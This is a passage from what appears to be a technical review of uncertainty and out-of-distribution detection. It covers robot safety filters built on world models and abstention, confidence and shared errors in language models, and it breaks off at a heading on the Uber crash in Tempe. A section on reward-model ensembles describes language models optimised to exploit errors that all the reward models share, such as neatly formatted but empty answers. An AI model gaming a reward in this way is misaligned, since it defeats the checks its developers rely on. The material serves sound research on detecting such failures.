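The slippery zone of Cao and Bansal and the road with unobserved ice belong in the upper right of the table, and distorted photos that a robust classifier still classifies correctly belong in the lower left. Li and colleagues note that designers build networks to ignore harmless changes, such as an object's position in the picture. A detector that uses the same network's predictions to detect those changes works against that design.

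### What a chosen OOD dataset can't show

OOD inputs include everything outside the training distribution, so no collection of test datasets can cover them. D'Angelo and Henning make this point about high-dimensional data in particular. For example, the classifier trained with noise did well on noise and house numbers but missed 71% of CIFAR-100 photos. A researcher who tested it only on noise and house numbers would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

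Tuning may also make published figures better than a filter's performance in use. According to *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, most methods were developed and tuned on benchmarks of natural images. The paper's own experiments retune the methods for each benchmark, using OOD examples where the benchmark provides them. This is a fair way to compare methods, but an engineer who deploys a filter has no examples of the unexpected inputs it will meet.

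D'Angelo and Henning suggest generating inputs on which the model is certain and checking whether they resemble the training data. If many of them don't, the model's certainty is not evidence that an input is similar to its training data. Unlike a benchmark, this test doesn't require guessing which OOD inputs will occur, but generating the inputs is difficult when they are large images. The test also can't reveal a changed outcome, because it too examines only the inputs.

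A benchmark also fixes the proportion of OOD inputs and treats every miss as equally bad. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 67 false alarms for each OOD input it catches. Staff who handle those alarms have a strong reason to raise the threshold, which makes the detector miss more OOD inputs. Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 indicates which missed inputs would have led to harm.

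## Experiments on robot safety filters

In robot experiments, researchers can measure harm directly by counting collisions and toppled towers. They can also test a case that image benchmarks leave out, in which everything looks normal but the robot's actions no longer have their usual effects.

### A filter built on a world model

Most of these experiments use a latent safety filter, which works on compressed camera images. An encoder network turns each image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. Together, the two networks form a latent world model. A classifier trained on labelled recordings gives each latent state a margin l(z), which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure, such as a collision.

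SafeOpt judges one setting at a time, but a moving robot must also avoid states from which it can no longer prevent a failure. A latent safety filter therefore uses a value function, an idea from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability:

V(z) = min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. The value V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the margin is the distance to a wall. If a car is 5 metres away and hard braking would stop it 1 metre from the wall, the margin is 5 and the value is 1. A negative value means the robot will fail whatever it does.

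At each step, the robot's task controller proposes an action, and the filter predicts the latent state that would follow. If the value of that state is above a threshold δ, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, a backup controller chooses the action with the highest value.

The value function is a neural network trained on the world model's predictions, not on real driving. If the road is icy and the car would slide 2 metres further than predicted, the real value is −1, but the filter still computes 1 and lets the car continue.

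### UNISafe

UNISafe, the filter of Seo and colleagues, adds ensemble disagreement to the margin. It computes the disagreement u of five or ten networks with an entropy formula like the one for classifiers. With a threshold ε and a positive constant κ, the margin becomes

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

The margin is negative whenever the disagreement exceeds ε, even if the classifier predicts no failure. Since the value function keeps the lowest margin on the path ahead, the robot also avoids states that lead unavoidably to high disagreement, so it can turn away several steps early.

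In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table compares UNISafe with LatentSafe, a filter without the disagreement term. In the harder version, the blocks varied in size, weight and friction.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Failed, harder version | Unfinished, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 52% | 0% |
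| LatentSafe | 30% | 1% | 49% | 0% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 22% | 14% |

The harder version suggests that ensemble disagreement can help even when the physics changes. But the blocks' size, weight and friction varied together, and the cameras can see size, so the ensemble may not have responded to weight or friction at all.

The filter's drawbacks depended on the task controller. With a controller that imitates successful recordings, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15% but raised the share of unfinished attempts from 4% to 28%.

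Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded Jenga attempts in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with LatentSafe, even though LatentSafe had a stricter threshold on the value.

The choice of ε strongly affects how often the filter misclassifies unsafe states as safe. In a car simulation, the calibrated filter classified 5% of the unsafe states as safe. Raising ε by 0.3 increased this to 56%.

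Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be biased even in situations that count as familiar, and that a separately trained ensemble may not reflect the world model's errors. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbance. If even the backup action produces high disagreement, an extra rule halts the robot so a person can help. This rule depends on the same disagreement score, so an error that all the networks share can't trigger it.

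### Disagreement that fades while the error grows

A filter has to predict many steps ahead, and small errors add up. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement grows as these errors do. They used the type of world model found in Dreamer, a popular system for learning control from images, which UNISafe also builds on.

The experiments used four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, with the model trained on each task using five random seeds. Disagreement was measured among five additional networks. For each trained model, the ten states with the lowest disagreement counted as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. The model predicted 50 steps ahead, ten times from each state. The same actions were then run in the simulator, and the predicted body positions were compared with the simulated ones.

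The error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low from familiar states, while from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the familiar level. Some fall was likely anyway, because Berger and colleagues had selected the unfamiliar states for their unusually high disagreement. This selection can't explain why disagreement stayed low from familiar states as the error grew.

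Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect. The world model has mostly learned from familiar motion, so its predictions drift back towards familiar latent states even when the real body does something else. The networks have plenty of training data for those states, so their predictions agree. In two-dimensional plots of the latent states, predictions from unfamiliar states moved into regions that were common in training. By contrast, an ensemble that works directly with joint positions rather than images gave unstable predictions and high disagreement. Berger and colleagues call this part of their analysis qualitative and don't regard its findings as definitive.

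The world models also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues suggest that the system often performs well in the familiar regions. The corresponding danger for a safety filter is that a prediction may drift from an accident to a safe-looking state, as when a car jumped off an obstacle in the predictions of Seo and colleagues.

UNISafe has some protection against this. Its value function keeps the lowest margin on the path, so one step above the threshold can lower the value even if disagreement falls afterwards. But a prediction can also go wrong through many small errors, each with disagreement below the threshold, in which case disagreement never triggers the filter.

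The attractor effect may not occur in every world model. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested a model on pushing a T-shaped block across a table. Its encoder was pretrained on general images and kept fixed. Disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, but its rank correlation with the real error in the block's position fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 by step 15.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranked prediction errors usefully only near the training data. In a driving simulator, Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, found that predicted states gradually lost information about obstacles. A classifier's AUROC for detecting obstacles from the latent states fell from 0.85 on states from real observations to 0.71 after 15 predicted steps. Disagreement indicated obstacles no better than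 chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. The simulator results are weaker evidence because they come from a single trained model and an ensemble isn't designed to find obstacles.

### A car that moves faster than predicted

Cao and Bansal's slippery zone produces a simpler failure, in which the world changes after training. None of the 1,500 training runs included the zone. UNISafe's networks still received ordinary positions and steering commands inside it, so the disagreement between their predictions stayed below the threshold until the collision.

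The car experiment shows that this silent failure can happen, but doesn't measure how often it would happen. It is a case study, and Cao and Bansal designed the zone to isolate the problem.

### A value function that checks itself

The same slippery zone defeated a filter that does use feedback. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, present ACoFi, which adjusts the filter's threshold during operation. Before an action, the filter predicts its value, Q. After the action, it takes a new image and recalculates the value as R. The score is

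max(Q − R, 0)

If actions are repeatedly less safe than predicted, the score is positive. ACoFi then raises the threshold using the adaptive conformal method of Gibbs and Candès, so the backup controller takes over sooner.

In the slippery zone, the score stayed at zero for several steps. The recalculated value, R, was at least as high as the predicted one, so the threshold didn't adapt and the car crashed. R depends on a real image, but the network that turns the image into a value had learned from predictions at the normal speed, so the two values can agree and both be wrong.

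Huriot and colleagues had reported good results under changed dynamics. When they randomly varied a simulated car's speed between zero and twice the normal speed, ACoFi averaged 2.0 unsafe steps per run of about 600 steps, compared with 3.8 for a fixed threshold. But they counted a step as unsafe when the learned value fell below a limit, so an error in the value function would also affect the count. Their random speeds also averaged out to the training speed, while the slippery zone always made the car faster.

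ACoFi's theorem has the same restriction. It limits how often, in the long run, the learned value falls below a calculated bound, but it does not limit collisions. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee. They assume that errors in the learned value tend to accompany changes in real safety, an assumption that the slippery zone violates.

### An arm that keeps stopping

Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They caused additional prediction errors by changing the time step of the world model or by giving it images that were up to four steps old.

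Under these conditions, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but it also caused frequent stalls. Cao and Bansal suspect that the arm's many kinds of contact and larger range of actions make the networks disagree more often than in the car simulation. They also point out that toppling a vase is irreversible, whereas an unfinished attempt leaves everything intact. Stopping is therefore the less harmful error on a table top, but a robot that rarely finishes its task is of little use.

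The encoder can also cause unnecessary stops. If it maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state, any filter that uses only latent states must treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If 30 of 100 safe actions fall into cells that also contain an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must block at least 30% of the safe actions to catch every unsafe action in the data.

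A filter that can distinguish cases within a cell may do better, but it can't recover information that the encoder discarded. In a simulated navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three designs with the same limit on missed hazards. The filter with a separate encoder, trained only to distinguish safe from unsafe outcomes, refused the fewest safe actions.

### A forceful throw and delayed images

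In their hardware experiments, Cao and Bansal had a robot arm throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They ran four filters (LatentSafe, UNISafe, ACoFi and their own) under three conditions. For each combination, they replayed 20 recordings that had originally failed and 20 that had succeeded, for 480 runs in total. They counted a failed recording as rescued if the filter stopped the tomato from landing outside the bin.

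Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued a substantial number of recordings. In the next condition, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. LatentSafe and ACoFi rescued few of these recordings, while UNISafe and the new filter rescued many. The jerk was an unusual action, so UNISafe's networks disagreed about its result.

In the last condition, the world model received images that were ten steps old, a delay of two-thirds of a second. UNISafe now responded weakly. In one run that Cao and Bansal examined in detail, its ensemble disagreement stayed below the threshold despite high prediction error. The best of the three older filters rescued half as many recordings as the new one. Cao and Bansal suggest that the ensemble's disagreement stays low because delayed images still look like training images.

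The replays favour UNISafe in one respect. Each recording contains a fixed sequence of actions, so the task controller can't react to an intervention and lead the robot into the repeated stops seen in the simulation.

### Unusual inputs and changed dynamics

The throw and the slippery zone both made the predictions wrong, but only the throw gave the ensemble an unusual input. Khan and Šiljak tested this distinction more directly by running the same 200 block-pushing episodes with and without a change. On a slippery floor, where the block kept sliding after a push, the error in its predicted position rose to 2.8 times its usual size while disagreement fell by 23%. With the threshold set to give a 5% false-alarm rate, disagreement flagged only 2% of the slippery runs. A change in lighting did not affect the physics but raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of the physical changes.

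| Change | Input to the ensemble | Physical behaviour | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful throw | Unusual action | Unusual motion | High |
| Slippery zone for the car | Ordinary | Changed | Below the threshold |
| Delayed images | Ordinary but out of date | Unchanged | Weak response |
| Slippery floor for the block | Ordinary images, different motion | Changed | Fell by 23% |
| New lighting | Unusual images | Unchanged | Rose by 13% |

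The block's world model received three successive images, so it could in principle have detected the sliding. A simple classifier using the same image features distinguished the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77. To find out whether the world model used this information, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion. On the slippery floor, the published model's prediction error fell by 2.5% instead of rising.

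This happened because the model was trained on the normal floor, where the block moved only while the arm pushed it, so the current image and the next action were nearly enough to predict the result. Friction never varied, so the model could predict well without learning to recognise it. Adding more networks wouldn't fix this, because each would learn to ignore the same evidence. Khan and Šiljak expect that training with varied friction would fix this case, but some other property would still be constant in training and might change later.

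The ensemble had only three networks, trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model, and the experiments covered a single task. Better-trained networks could change the alarm rates. The test with copied images is more convincing because the fully trained model gave the same result.

### Comparing predictions with observations

A robot can detect changed dynamics by comparing its last prediction with what happened. When Khan and Šiljak gave the block an unexpected shove, the prediction error, measured as the difference between the predicted and observed latent states, flagged 85% of the runs at a 5% false-alarm rate. Ensemble disagreement flagged 6%, because the shove had not yet appeared in the ensemble's input. On the slippery floor, the prediction error roughly doubled.

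Cao and Bansal build their filter on this comparison. After each step, the filter calculates the prediction error

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

where ẑ is the predicted latent state and z is the one inferred from the new image. From recent errors, the adaptive conformal method calculates a radius. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest value it finds. At the start of a run, when it has few errors to learn from, it uses the largest allowed radius.

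Suppose the predicted next state has a value of 0.40, the threshold is 0.20, and the value can fall by 0.15 for each unit of distance. With a radius of 1, the lowest value is 0.25 and the robot continues. If larger errors increase the radius to 2, the lowest value is 0.10 and the backup controller takes over.

The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. On the simulated arm with additional errors, the new filter completed the task more often than any other. It failed much less often than LatentSafe and ACoFi, though more often than UNISafe. The search takes 40 milliseconds per step, which fits within the 67 milliseconds available on the real arm.

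The statistical guarantee is weak. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the hardware settings, the theorem states that with probability at least 75%, this happens on no more than

45% + 17/T

of the steps, where T is the number of steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is 56%.

Even this limit holds only if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. The filter's own interventions can break this condition by producing recovery movements that may be missing from the calibration data. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this problem and say their method provides no formal guarantee of safety.

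The prediction error can also rise for harmless reasons. In one tomato run, it jumped when the arm grasped the dustpan and the tomato bounced chaotically. The error could also stay too small. If the encoder discards the feature that has changed, the predicted and observed latent states may still match. If the value function never learned that a state is dangerous, searching nearby states may not produce a low value.

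The filter can react only after an error has begun. At 15 steps per second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 1.3 metres before the next image can reveal a mistake. That may leave enough time to brake for a distant obstacle, but if a robot loses its grip on a glass, the first large prediction error may appear when the glass is already falling. Disagreement can warn of a problem before the robot acts if the image or the proposed action is unusual. Cao and Bansal compared the two signals but did not test a filter that combines them.

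## Experiments on abstention in language models

Unlike a robot, a language model that answers a factual question usually gets no immediate feedback, so a filter has to show or withhold the answer before anyone has checked it. Researchers use four main kinds of score to make this choice, and each relies on an assumption that can fail when the answer is false.

### Four scores and their assumptions

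A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives p, the probability of the whole answer, and the simplest uncertainty score is −log p. Another score is stated confidence, a number between 0% and 100% that the system prompts the model to give.

The third score measures agreement among several answers that the model generates to the same question with some randomness. Such answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, so Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023. A separate program groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and

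semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose we ask a model ten times where a conference took place. It answers "Vienna" four times, "It was in Vienna" three times and "Geneva" three times. Counting these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.09. Grouping them by meaning gives 70% Vienna and 30% Geneva, with an entropy of 0.61. If all ten answers were "Vienna", the entropy would be zero, even if the conference took place in Geneva.

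The fourth score is disagreement among different models that answer the same question or check each other's answers.

| Score | Assumption | False answer with low uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's probabilities follow the truth | A misconception that is common in the training text |
| Stated confidence | The stated number follows the model's accuracy | An answer from a model whose training favoured confident replies |
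| Agreement among samples | A model that lacks the answer gives varied answers | The same wrong answer in every sample |
| Disagreement among models | Different models make different errors | An error that the models share |

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current uncertainty scores measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other, not whether they are correct. That is true, but consistent answers could still be correct more often than inconsistent ones, so we need experiments to find out how well the scores work.

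### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer, rather than on facts it never learned. They tested seven models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and kept only the trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They put an irrelevant paragraph before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students take a test, and the text contains spelling mistakes and encourages guessing.

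Some of the answers were now wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty with three scores: the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each score, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain, whichever score they used.

Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the wrong answers from the original Mistral model had a probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-trained version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

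The confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would explain. For the original Mistral on one trivia dataset, 28% of the questions with a confident error under either introduction had one under both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors.

These percentages are shares of a selected group of errors, not of all answers, and the same thresholds caught the other 60% to 90% of that group. The models are also small by current standards. *HACK* (2025) applies the same distinction between errors from missing knowledge and errors on questions the model can answer. Errors of the second kind depend on the wording around the question, so a filter that asks again with the same introduction might miss an error that a different introduction might expose.

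### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how far agreement among a model's repeated answers can be trusted. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 answers to each question per run. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The majority answer counts as the model's answer and is accepted if at least 80% of the samples agree.

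| Model | Wrong on all questions | Share accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason first | 42% | 59% | 28% |

The filter barely helped with the largest model, lowering the error rate from 52% to 48%, and silent failures made up about 37% of all questions. The smaller model was slightly more accurate overall but repeated its answers less often, so agreement among them was more informative. Prompting it to reason first helped further. Without that prompt, 39% of the accepted answers on the same set of questions were wrong.

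Agreement among a model's repeated answers correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test that Ding examined, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. It was more useful on competition mathematics, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, than on questions with four options, where a model can easily repeat a wrong choice for a trivial reason. Shuffling the options showed that part of the agreement came from their position.

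GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Ding also ran a smaller, exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and found the same overconfidence in the strongest model. The two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance would explain, which makes adding a second model a less promising way to fix the filter.

### Errors that different models share

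*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured such overlap on a much larger scale. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

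Random choice is a low baseline for how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing two weak models with two strong ones will reduce errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may pass the filter because the models agree.

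The effect on a filter follows from a short formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Suppose two models judge whether claims are true, and they wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims are accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 2.9% of false claims, and with a correlation of 0.26, about 2.2%.

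Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations in 15 open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Mixing families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

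When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written judgements instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Some of these errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share at least one error. Counting such contradictions proved that at least 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false. This check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

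Adding many models doesn't remove the problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 questions from MATH-500, a mathematics test, all 67 were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all would be wrong on only 2.3%.

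Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, as if their errors were independent. If either none or exactly two of the models miss each question, all three never fail together. But the same pairwise rates are possible if either one or all three miss each question, and then all three fail together on a quarter of the questions.

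Models that are all wrong may still give different answers, in which case a filter based on disagreement would abstain. The 5.2% is therefore an upper limit on the share of questions where all 67 models agreed on a wrong answer. It also rests on 17 questions and automatic grading, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong. On GPQA Diamond without the answer options, no model in Chen's pool gave a correct answer to any of the hardest 12.7% of the questions.

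### Reward models under optimisation

Shared errors do more damage when a system selects for them. A reward model is a network that learns from human choices to score a language model's answers. Developers train the language model to get high scores, or generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. One defence is to train several reward models and use each answer's lowest score, so that an answer scores well only if every model rates it highly.

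Suppose three reward models score a useful answer 6, 7 and 8, and all three score an empty but neatly formatted list 8. The list has a higher average and a higher minimum score than the useful answer, and its scores vary less.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model ensemble in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). In one kind, the members shared a pretrained base and differed only in the random seed of their later training, while in the other, each member was pretrained separately. Both kinds reduced the exploitation of reward errors compared with a single reward model, and separate pretraining worked better. Neither eliminated it, because all members sometimes overrated the same features, such as answers formatted as lists. Ensemble disagreement does not measure this shared bias, and optimisation pushes the language model towards it.

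Many developers now use ordinary language models as judges to grade answers or supply rewards, and these judges have similar problems. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues cite two results from 2026. Kohli found that nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much independent information as two, and Afrin and Shihab showed that averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove an error they all share, and that the error can't be detected from those scores.

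### Questions that leave something out

In all the experiments so far, each question or claim had one correct answer. People often ask questions that have several correct answers or can't be answered without more information. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares these cases using 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one answer. The second has several, any of which is correct, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third lacks a necessary detail, such as a question about when "that building" was built that doesn't identify the building.

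The comparison covers 16 scores and five models, including GPT-4.1. It measures how well each score ranks bad answers above good ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For questions with a missing detail, only a request for clarification counts as a good answer.

| Score | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer, mixed with missing details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
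| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Questions with several valid answers and questions with a missing detail cause opposite errors. If a question has five valid answers and the model gives each a probability of 20%, −log p is 1.6 for each, and the filter may withhold an answer that is certain to be right. When a detail is missing, the model tends to answer under the same interpretation every time. Its uncertainty was lower in these cases than for ordinary wrong answers, so a threshold set to catch wrong answers would miss many of them.

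The models almost never asked for clarification, but the prompt told them to give only a short answer with no extra text, which discourages questions. They might ask more often in a normal conversation. A limited test on two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, found the same decline in scores when questions had several answers or lacked a detail.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report an even sharper decline in *The Illusion of Certainty*, where scores that work well on unambiguous questions become nearly random on ambiguous ones. The usual tests of uncertainty scores contain no ambiguous questions, so they would not have revealed this. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that a separate signal for ambiguity helps predict errors, though its method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity.

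### Separating a vague question from a hard one

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, treat the missing detail as a separate source of uncertainty. Let z be what the user really meant and θ the choice of model from an ensemble. Let q_zθ be the probabilities that model θ gives to the answers once z is clear, q_θ their average over possible meanings, and q the average over models as well. With H for entropy and KL for the divergence between two predictions,

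H(q) = E[H(q_zθ)] + E[KL(q_zθ‖q_θ)] + E[KL(q_θ‖q)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains when the question is clear. The second, specification uncertainty, is how much uncertainty clarifying the question would remove on average. The third is disagreement between the models.

Suppose someone asks who won "the race" and could equally mean either of two races. If every model is sure who won each race, and the winners are different people, the total uncertainty is log 2, or 0.69, and all of it is specification uncertainty. If there was only one race and every model gives two runners a 50% chance each, the total is again 0.69, but all of it belongs to the first term. The system should ask which race the user means in the first case and abstain or look up the result in the second, but the total can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

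To estimate the terms, Vashurin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna write five possible clarifications of each question. They tested the method on 1,971 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which 1,141 questions have more than one interpretation. The ordinary total, computed without clarifications, detected the ambiguous questions no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.50 for three ensembles. Specification uncertainty did better, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.67, but would still miss many of them.

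The gain was smaller in another test, where the missing information was easier to notice. The researchers deleted the key passage from a text before asking about it. Ordinary total uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78, and specification uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.79.

A filter would need both specification uncertainty and the ordinary score, with a threshold for each. On AmbigQA's unambiguous questions, the ordinary score detected wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.53 to 0.72 for specification uncertainty. Specification uncertainty also depends on a list of clarifications written by a model. If the list omits what the user meant, specification uncertainty can be low on a question that badly needs clarifying.

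### Training that rewards an answer

A language model can also abstain without an external threshold, by replying that it doesn't know or that the question lacks information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models do this, using more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out essential information. For example, a person asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

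The main measure, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from nearly 100% on one dataset of unknown facts to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained at almost the same average rate. A small language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human grades on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

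Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the models they were built from. It was lower even on mathematics and science questions, the main subjects of the reasoning training. On questions with the background removed, the reasoning models often invented the missing facts and then calculated an answer. When the researchers let one of these models reason for longer, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly but abstained no more often on the unanswerable ones, and on one dataset it abstained less often.

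The reasoning text often mentioned doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. A filter that reads only the final answer would miss these doubts. Grading the reasoning text as well caught more of the unanswerable questions, but it also counted more answerable ones as abstentions.

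Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause. It rewards correct final answers and is calculated only on questions that have one, so it never favours abstaining. The reward is therefore misspecified for deployment, where some questions have no answer. In a series of models whose developers published every training stage, abstention fell after the stage that used such a reward.

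This explanation also suggests that developers can fix the problem by training on unanswerable questions. Adding a system prompt that described when to abstain, which is easier than training, raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without making them much more likely to refuse answerable questions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and only two pairs isolate the effect of reasoning training, so the 24% figure doesn't describe the models companies sell today.

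### What stated confidence is worth

A model that abstains more often isn't necessarily more useful, since it could refuse everything. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the user requires. If the user requires 90%, a wrong answer scores −9, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

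Suppose the model states a confidence s. The system answers for every user whose requirement t is at most s. Averaging over all requirements between 0 and 1 gives

- s for a correct answer
- s + log(1 − s) for a wrong answer

A wrong answer with 50% confidence scores −0.19, one with 90% scores −1.40, and one with 99% scores −3.62. A system that always abstains scores 0, so a negative average means users would have been better off without the answers. The average gives equal weight to cautious and careless users, but Wu and colleagues also provide a version that a hospital could weight towards high confidence requirements.

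The twelve models tested included DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and GPT-4o. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, every model had a positive score, between 0.39 and 0.76. DeepSeek-R1 was right 92% of the time and scored 0.76. It would have scored 0.72 if it had stated 92% confidence for every answer, so its stated confidence carried a little information about which answers were right.

On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, every model had a negative score, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy was between 9% and 33%, and the models' stated confidence was far too high. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o scored −5.06, while the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss scored 0.57. The more accurate models generally had better scores, so current models may well do better than these. But the difference between the MedQA and SimpleQA results shows that a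 good result on one kind of question doesn't carry over to another.

On SimpleQA, asking Llama 3.3 for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised its score from −2.97 to −0.25. Recalibration, which maps the model's stated confidence to its observed accuracy on questions with known answers, raised the score to 0.02.

After recalibration, Llama 3.3 scored about 0.02. It was right on about 19% of the questions, and a system that stated 19% confidence every time would score about the same. Recalibration removed nearly all of the damage from overconfidence, but the confidence scores still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. At any strict threshold, the filter would be safe mainly because it would let almost no answers through.

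## Investigations of accidents and deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers can see the uncertainty score and know the right answer. Accident investigators know what harm occurred, but companies seldom publish the scores their systems computed beforehand. An accident can also combine several causes, such as a wrong model, a stopping threshold set too high, and someone switching off a safeguard that would have worked.

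### Uber's test vehicle in Tempe

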